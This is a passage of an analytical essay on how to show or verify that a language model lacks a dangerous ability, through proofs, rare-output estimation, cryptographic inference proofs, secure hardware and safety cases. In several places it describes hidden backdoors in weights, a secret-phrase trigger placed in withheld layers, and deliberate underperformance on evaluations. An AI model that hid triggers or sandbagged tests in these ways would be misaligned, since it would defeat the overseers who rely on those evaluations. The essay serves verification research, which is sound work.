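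Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three. They examine attention, copying and the direct path separately and assume the worst case for each, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, the worst case for copying might require the largest number to be 10, while the worst case for attention requires it to be 60. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases.

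| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check each part separately, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check each part separately, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path and use the crudest error limit | 2 million | 0.0003% |

They compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them in the shortest class. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. To measure how much of the mechanism a proof used, they counted the values an analyst would still have to measure to describe the network fully. The count was about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the three-number proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better when the explanation fit the network more closely, with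 attention closer to the simple rule "larger numbers get more attention".

Gross and colleagues also tested the approach on 604 more networks trained on other sequence lengths. They left feed-forward steps, normalisation and harder tasks to later work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest using compact proofs more broadly, to judge explanations of networks. They describe two groups of researchers who studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. An analyst who can turn each explanation into a proof can compare the proofs' lengths and guarantees to help choose between the explanations.

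### Errors that add up

The main obstacle to larger proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Any short description of a network leaves something out, and the proof has to assume that the omitted part causes the largest possible error. In a real network, the omitted parts mostly behave like random noise and partly cancel. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100. If each of 12 layers multiplied the overestimate by ten, the final error bound would be a trillion times too large.

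This happened even in the one-layer network. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and a simple approximation of the combined matrix has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, the length of a proof would depend on the network's noise as well as on its mechanism.

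### Turning the proof around

All the guarantees in the table are lower bounds on accuracy, but a claim of inability needs an upper bound. The general method can provide one because it can put a lower bound on any score, including the error rate. For example, proving that a network's error rate is at least 90% proves that its accuracy is at most 10%.

A proof of a lower bound on accuracy counts any sequence it cannot settle as a failure, but a proof of an upper bound has to count it as a success, because some part of the network that nobody understands might produce the right answer. Explaining one mechanism can therefore be enough to show that a network succeeds, while showing that it fails requires limits on everything the rest of the network could contribute. Compounding errors make those limits very loose.

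For some pairs of tasks, a lower bound on a network's accuracy at one gives an upper bound on its accuracy at the other. If a network correctly names the largest of four numbers on at least 95.3% of sequences, it can correctly name the smallest on at most about 4.7%, because it gives only one answer per sequence and the two correct answers differ on all but 64 sequences. This bound is specific to the network's weights and takes 34 million operations to check. No bound based on the architecture alone could have shown it, because the network uses the numbers only as labels, and reversing the labels turns a network that finds the largest into one with the same architecture that finds the smallest equally well.

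The trick works because the two tasks use the same inputs and each input has a single right answer. A language model gives different kinds of answers to different prompts, so proving that it writes good poems when asked for poems does not limit its ability to write exploits when asked for exploits. A proof that bounds this ability would have to show that, across all prompts asking for exploits, the model rarely or never writes one that works. That requires a usable description of which outputs are working exploits, and nobody has one.

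### Estimates without full proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about errors with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded their project, has centred its work on a similar idea. It wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often the model will do something, without guaranteeing that the estimate is right.

*Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10^−18. Measuring this by testing would take about 10^18 runs, but an analyst who understands the structure could estimate each condition separately with only about three million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If one unusual kind of input triggers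 all three, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people, but it must support deduction. Suppose an algorithm has no information about a network's structure, runs it on 100 inputs and gets the output 1 each time. Random testing would estimate that the output is always 1. ARC's algorithm should count only those 100 outputs toward its estimate, because it has no basis for deducing that the other inputs give the same result.

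ARC expects that someone could build the explanation while training the network, using about as much compute as the training itself. That might suit a developer, but an inspector who receives only the trained weights would have to find the explanation some other way.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a transformer ranks a particular token first on random prompts, such as strings of English words. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. They found the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion prompts. Each method could run the network only 65,536 times, so ordinary testing would usually find no prompt on which the token ranked first.

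Two of the methods search for prompts that make the rare output more likely, then correct for how unusual those prompts are. Two others record the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolate. The better extrapolation method splits each recorded activity vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both kinds beat ordinary testing, and the search methods did best.

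A search is an awkward basis for an upper bound because it estimates zero whenever it finds no prompt that works. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens for the rarest outputs. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activity as independent when they are not. Parulekar and Liu also point out that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an inspector would not have.

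Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activity vector in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the estimate is one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was more accurate than extrapolation for the one- and four-layer networks and about equal for the two-layer network. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could score better. A safety evaluator would usually rather overestimate a danger than underestimate it, but none of the methods guarantees that its errors will be overestimates.

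In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC describe a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They studied networks made only of feed-forward layers, with random weights and random inputs. Their algorithm starts with the average and spread of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them. More detailed versions also track correlations and other departures from a bell curve.

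For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error 10 to 100 times lower than testing with the same computation. The advantage was larger for rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 test runs, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%, and it outperformed the other methods down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than testing.

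These networks were untrained, so their weights had no structure to analyse. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and expect that they will require access to the history of their training. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Its longer-term plan, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

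Even an accurate estimate is an average over some distribution of prompts, so it doesn't establish a bound that holds for every prompt, and neither does random testing. If GPT-2's 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens are equally likely, a single prompt that elicits a skill contributes only 10^−470 to the average. The experiments with trained transformers covered probabilities no lower than 10^−9.

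### Weights prepared by an adversary

An estimate based on how networks typically behave is least reliable when somebody has deliberately chosen unusual weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that handling such networks will require access to the process the adversary used to choose the weights, which an inspector is unlikely to have. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can give one class of networks a behaviour that inspection of the weights will not find.

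A proof about a network's weights holds even if an adversary chose those weights, but the adversary can choose weights that make such a proof hard to find.

Architecture-level bounds hold even if an adversary has hidden a behaviour in the weights, because they cover every possible setting of the weights. The hidden behaviour has to share the network's fixed number of bits with everything else the network stores, and it has to run within the same number of sequential steps.

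## Showing another party that a model lacks an ability

The inspector so far has had the weights and no reason to doubt where they came from. Often, though, a developer holds the weights and has to convince someone else, such as a regulator, a rival developer or another AI system. Even if the developer has a sound argument that those weights lack an ability, the other party has to check whether the developer is running different weights, has another model or tool that supplies the ability, or might train the model further after the inspection.

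### Whether the inspected weights are the ones in use

The simplest way to check whether two model files are identical is to compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from the files' contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An inspector can keep the hash of the file it examined and compare it with the hash of any file it receives later.

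Harmless changes also alter the hash. For example, developers often round weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory. The storage limit for the 16-bit file still applies to the rounded copy, but a claim that depends on the trained values may not, so the inspector should examine the file the developer will run.

A matching hash doesn't show which file the servers loaded, and providers do switch models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that did not fit Meta's published weights.

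An inspector with its own copy of the weights can rerun prompts and compare the answers, but rounding differences between runs can change them. *DiFR* (2025) mentions a test in which one model gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always chose the most probable token. Most tokens still match, so a method that tolerates small differences works well. Using 300 output tokens, *DiFR*'s method detected almost perfectly whether a provider had rounded the weights to 4 bits (AUC above 0.999).

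Spot checks like these are good at finding a provider who cheats on every request, but a provider who sent one request in 10,000 to a stronger model would escape 1,000 random checks about 90% of the time. Some methods compare the network's internal activity instead of its answers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a dishonest provider could take any text, run the approved model over it and record matching activity. Text written by a stronger model would then pass as the approved model's work.

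### Checking without handing over the weights

A developer may refuse to give its weights to a regulator or a rival. One way around this is to run the test on secure hardware, whose processor encrypts a program's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it, and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the test questions. The hardware then runs the test and signs the result, and neither side sees the other's data. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft sells a service of this kind, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

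The same hardware could run a program that reads the weights. It could count the layers, compare two rows of the embedding table or run a backdoor detector, and release only the answer. The reader could also be an AI system that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this option as very useful but dependent on favourable progress in AI. If the party to be convinced is an AI system, it could send a copy of itself to read the weights, and the hardware would erase the copy after it gave its verdict. The verdict would be no more reliable than AI systems' readings of weights are in general.

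*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying AI development, lists the weaknesses of secure hardware. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer and how it manages its encryption keys. The hardware gives limited protection against an owner who physically tampers with it, and current products typically can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

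Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the developer then computes a proof that the committed weights, run through a public architecture, produce that reply to that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. A stronger model's reply would fail the check unless the committed model would have given the same reply, which would put it within the committed model's ability.

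In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one processor handles about 110 tokens per second and that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for VerInf, an earlier system, on the same model. The other rows below come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) for GPT-2 Large, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) for zkLLM, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) for Sable.

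| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time | Multiple of an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s, without a graphics processor | not given |
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 2,048 | 48 s | 249 |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 93 s | 41–50 |
| VerInf | 400 billion weights | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | not given |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 1,024 | about 9 s | 72–94 |

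The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the rows show only the general scale. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of a 1,024-token text.

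A multiple-choice answer needs only one token. At the rate above, FlashProve would take about 2.6 hours of processor time to prove which answers a model gave to 1,000 such questions, and the evaluator would take under five hours to check the proofs. The evaluator would then know that the committed weights had produced the wrong answers. But the model could still have failed for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as refusal or deliberate underperformance.

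These proofs cover an integer version of the model, because floating-point results vary slightly from run to run. Sable's integer version chose the same most probable token as the original 32-billion-weight model at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If a developer serves a different version from the one used in the proofs, the proofs don't cover the replies its users receive.

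FlashProve keeps the architecture public and proves that each step of the stated layout was followed, so an inspector learns the number of layers and weights without seeing any of the weights. The inspector can then apply the limits on storage and depth to any reply that comes with a proof.

### Whether anything else supplies the ability

A proof covers only the replies that come with it, so it doesn't show what else the developer's computers are doing. How much that matters depends on the claim. For a public service, the regulator needs to know that every reply comes from the approved model and that the surrounding software calls no unapproved tools. Secure hardware can help with both because it can sign a statement covering that software as well as the weights.

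Proving every reply is impractical because each proof takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as an ordinary run. Even proving a random 1% of replies would take nearly as much processor time as serving all of them. The regulator would also have to choose the 1% after the developer had recorded its replies, so that the developer couldn't treat the sampled ones differently.

Two governments that distrust each other have a harder problem, since a forbidden model could run anywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checks on declared uses of AI computing from the search for undeclared ones. Hidden data centres need other evidence, but for known ones it proposes having secured chips rerun a sample of the declared work, while sensors such as power meters check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done there.

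Small errors in such accounting can hide a lot of computation. If the meters in a data centre with 100,000 processors were accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 processors could go unnoticed. An operator might also hide computation inside declared work. Processors handle many requests together in a batch, and an operator could add unreported requests to a batch when auditors can check outputs only approximately. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes this method and proposes exact checks for this reason.

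According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, statements signed by hardware inside a data centre are unlikely to be enough against a well-resourced state that controls the building. Measurements from outside are coarser but harder to fake. Their coarseness may help in negotiations, because a power meter reveals little about a rival's commercial secrets.

### Whether the weights will stay as they are

Comparing hashes or commitments shows whether the weights in service have changed since the inspection, but it can't stop someone from copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy. When the developer has published the weights, nobody can prevent this, so any claim that the model lacks an ability has to account for further training.

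Researchers have built ways to check training that a developer declares. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, which records the activity between blocks of layers during fine-tuning and recomputes selected blocks in secure hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training, tested on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion, and the largest proving workload for a 512-token check took 131 seconds. Both methods cover training that the developer has agreed to record, but an inspector worried about persistence needs evidence that no other training happened.

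*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. The inspector would have to detect any fine-tuning run large enough to create the ability, and fine-tuning tests can suggest how large such a run would be. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models used about 34 processor-hours. In the data centre described above, the 5,000 processors that the meters could miss would do that much computation in less than half a minute. Power measurements might reveal the training of a large new model, but preventing fine-tuning from adding the ability to the existing one depends mostly on controlling who can access its weights.

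A developer who updates a model every month needs a new inspection every month, unless the claim rests only on the architecture. Even if the weights don't change, a FlashProve commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. The developer must then make a new one, and the inspector needs evidence that it covers the same weights.

### When the inspector sees only part of the weights

Suppose a model has 40 layers, each with 250 million 16-bit weights, and the developer withholds layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The inspector receives the other 36 layers, the embedding table, the shapes of all the blocks and a hash of each withheld layer.

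The inspector can still work out the storage limit without knowing the values in the four withheld layers, which add 16 billion bits to the 144 billion in the visible ones. The inspector can also calculate the depth, which depends only on the shapes and the program that runs the model. Both calculations assume that the stated shapes are true, which a small program in secure hardware could confirm by counting. A cryptographic proof of one reply would confirm the layout used for that reply.

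*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a developer can make a model look bigger than it is by filling a large architecture with a small model and weights that do almost nothing. Some layers pass their input through unchanged, and wide layers carry the real signal in a small part of their width. The proofs are valid for the declared size, although the provider does only the small model's computation. This defrauds customers who pay for a large model, but it doesn't invalidate an upper bound, because the hollow model is one possible setting of the large architecture's weights and any limit on the architecture covers it.

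The inspector can be misled when a claim depends on the trained values. Suppose it searches the 36 visible layers for anything related to a certain toxin and finds nothing. The billion weights in the withheld layers could still hold the contents of about 36,000 technical documents of 5,000 words each, at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured. A skill can depend on far fewer than a billion weights, as the 6,144-weight edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B showed.

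Testing the model with the withheld layers removed would not show that the full model lacks the ability, because the shortened model might fail only for lack of those layers. The withheld layers could also work together with visible ones. For example, a withheld layer 20 might detect a secret phrase and add a signal that a visible layer 21 treats as an ordinary request for chemistry help, and nothing in layer 21 would look suspicious.

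Some claims about trained values still hold when some layers are withheld. For example, if two rows of the embedding table are identical, the model can't tell those two input tokens apart, because the withheld layers can't recover a difference that is already lost. A partial inspection can therefore support a claim about a part of the network that all the relevant information has to pass through, if the inspector sees all of that part.

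It also matters who chooses the hidden part. If the developer chooses, it can put anything incriminating there. If it first publishes hashes of all 40 layers and the inspector then picks 36 at random to open, a mechanism contained in one layer has a 10% chance of staying hidden. The chance is less than 1% for a mechanism spread over two layers, if either layer would reveal it. These figures assume that the inspector would recognise the mechanism in an opened layer, which current methods often fail to do.

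Random sampling works better for checking a computation, because each piece has a definite right answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a run of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, divided into 163 chunks. The provider first fixed the values at every boundary between chunks, then proved five chunks, three of them chosen at random. Proving took 1,259 seconds, and the integer run of the model, limited to eight tokens of context, took about 13 hours. If a provider used the wrong weights in one of the 161 chunks that could be picked at random, the three random picks would catch it only about 2% of the time. Over 100 checked replies, the chance of catching it would rise to about 85%.

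In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the client samples even smaller pieces, picking random paths through the network and checking each value along them against the committed weights. This takes little computation and gives evidence that the provider ran a particular set of weights, but it doesn't show what those weights can do.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

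A developer who wants to deploy a model can bring this evidence together in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual structure of an inability argument. A red team, thinking like attackers, lists strategies that could cause unacceptable harm and designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry them out. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning. It must also argue that the fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities the model has, that the model will stay incapable as it learns or changes during deployment, and that the red team finds strategies about as well as real attackers would.

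*Safety case template for frontier AI* works through such an argument for hacking. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this risk into known kinds of attack, which the developer can test for, and new kinds, which the developer can only watch for after release. For known attacks, the developer describes scenarios, such as a person without technical training using the model to attack critical infrastructure. The model must not raise this person's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity. Evaluators measure how well people at each level do on capture-the-flag challenges, then test the model in several ways, including by letting novices work with it.

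| Claim in the template | Evidence it relies on | What inspecting weights could add |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the easiest ways to cause harm | Research on attackers, expert opinion | Nothing |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't help in the scenario | Experiments with people, expert estimates | Nothing |
| The model scores below the next level of attacker | Tests, independent review | Proof of which weights gave the answers |
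| The evaluators brought out the model's best performance | Prompting, tools, fine-tuning | Edits to the weights that raise the score |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning | Probes and searches for hidden triggers |
| The developer will notice new risks and respond | Monitoring, plans for revision and shutdown | Comparison of hashes, training records |

The first two claims are about attackers and tasks, so no measurement of a network can support them. The claims in the middle rows are currently supported by tests of behaviour. Inspecting the weights could strengthen those claims, but it could replace the tests and the proxy tasks only for an ability proven to require a minimum network size or depth, such as reciting a very long list of random keys. No such minimum has been proven for any hacking scenario.

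The template assumes that if a model can't help in the easiest scenario, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. A model might fail to help a novice because it abandons promising approaches or mishandles tools, as gpt-oss-120b did in OpenAI's hacking tests. An expert could correct those mistakes and still benefit from the rest of the model's work, so the developer would have to test the expert scenario separately.

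The template raises several objections about the people making the argument. A company under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. A state-backed attacker may have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws. The company may also hesitate to withdraw a profitable model when monitoring finds a problem, and it can't withdraw one whose weights it has published. An outside inspector with the weights could repeat the fine-tuning with its own examples, which would reduce the evaluators' influence over the result.

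The template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggests that later versions attach probabilities. If an argument needs eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%. A mathematical proof about the weights that made one of them certain would raise that chance to about 70%.
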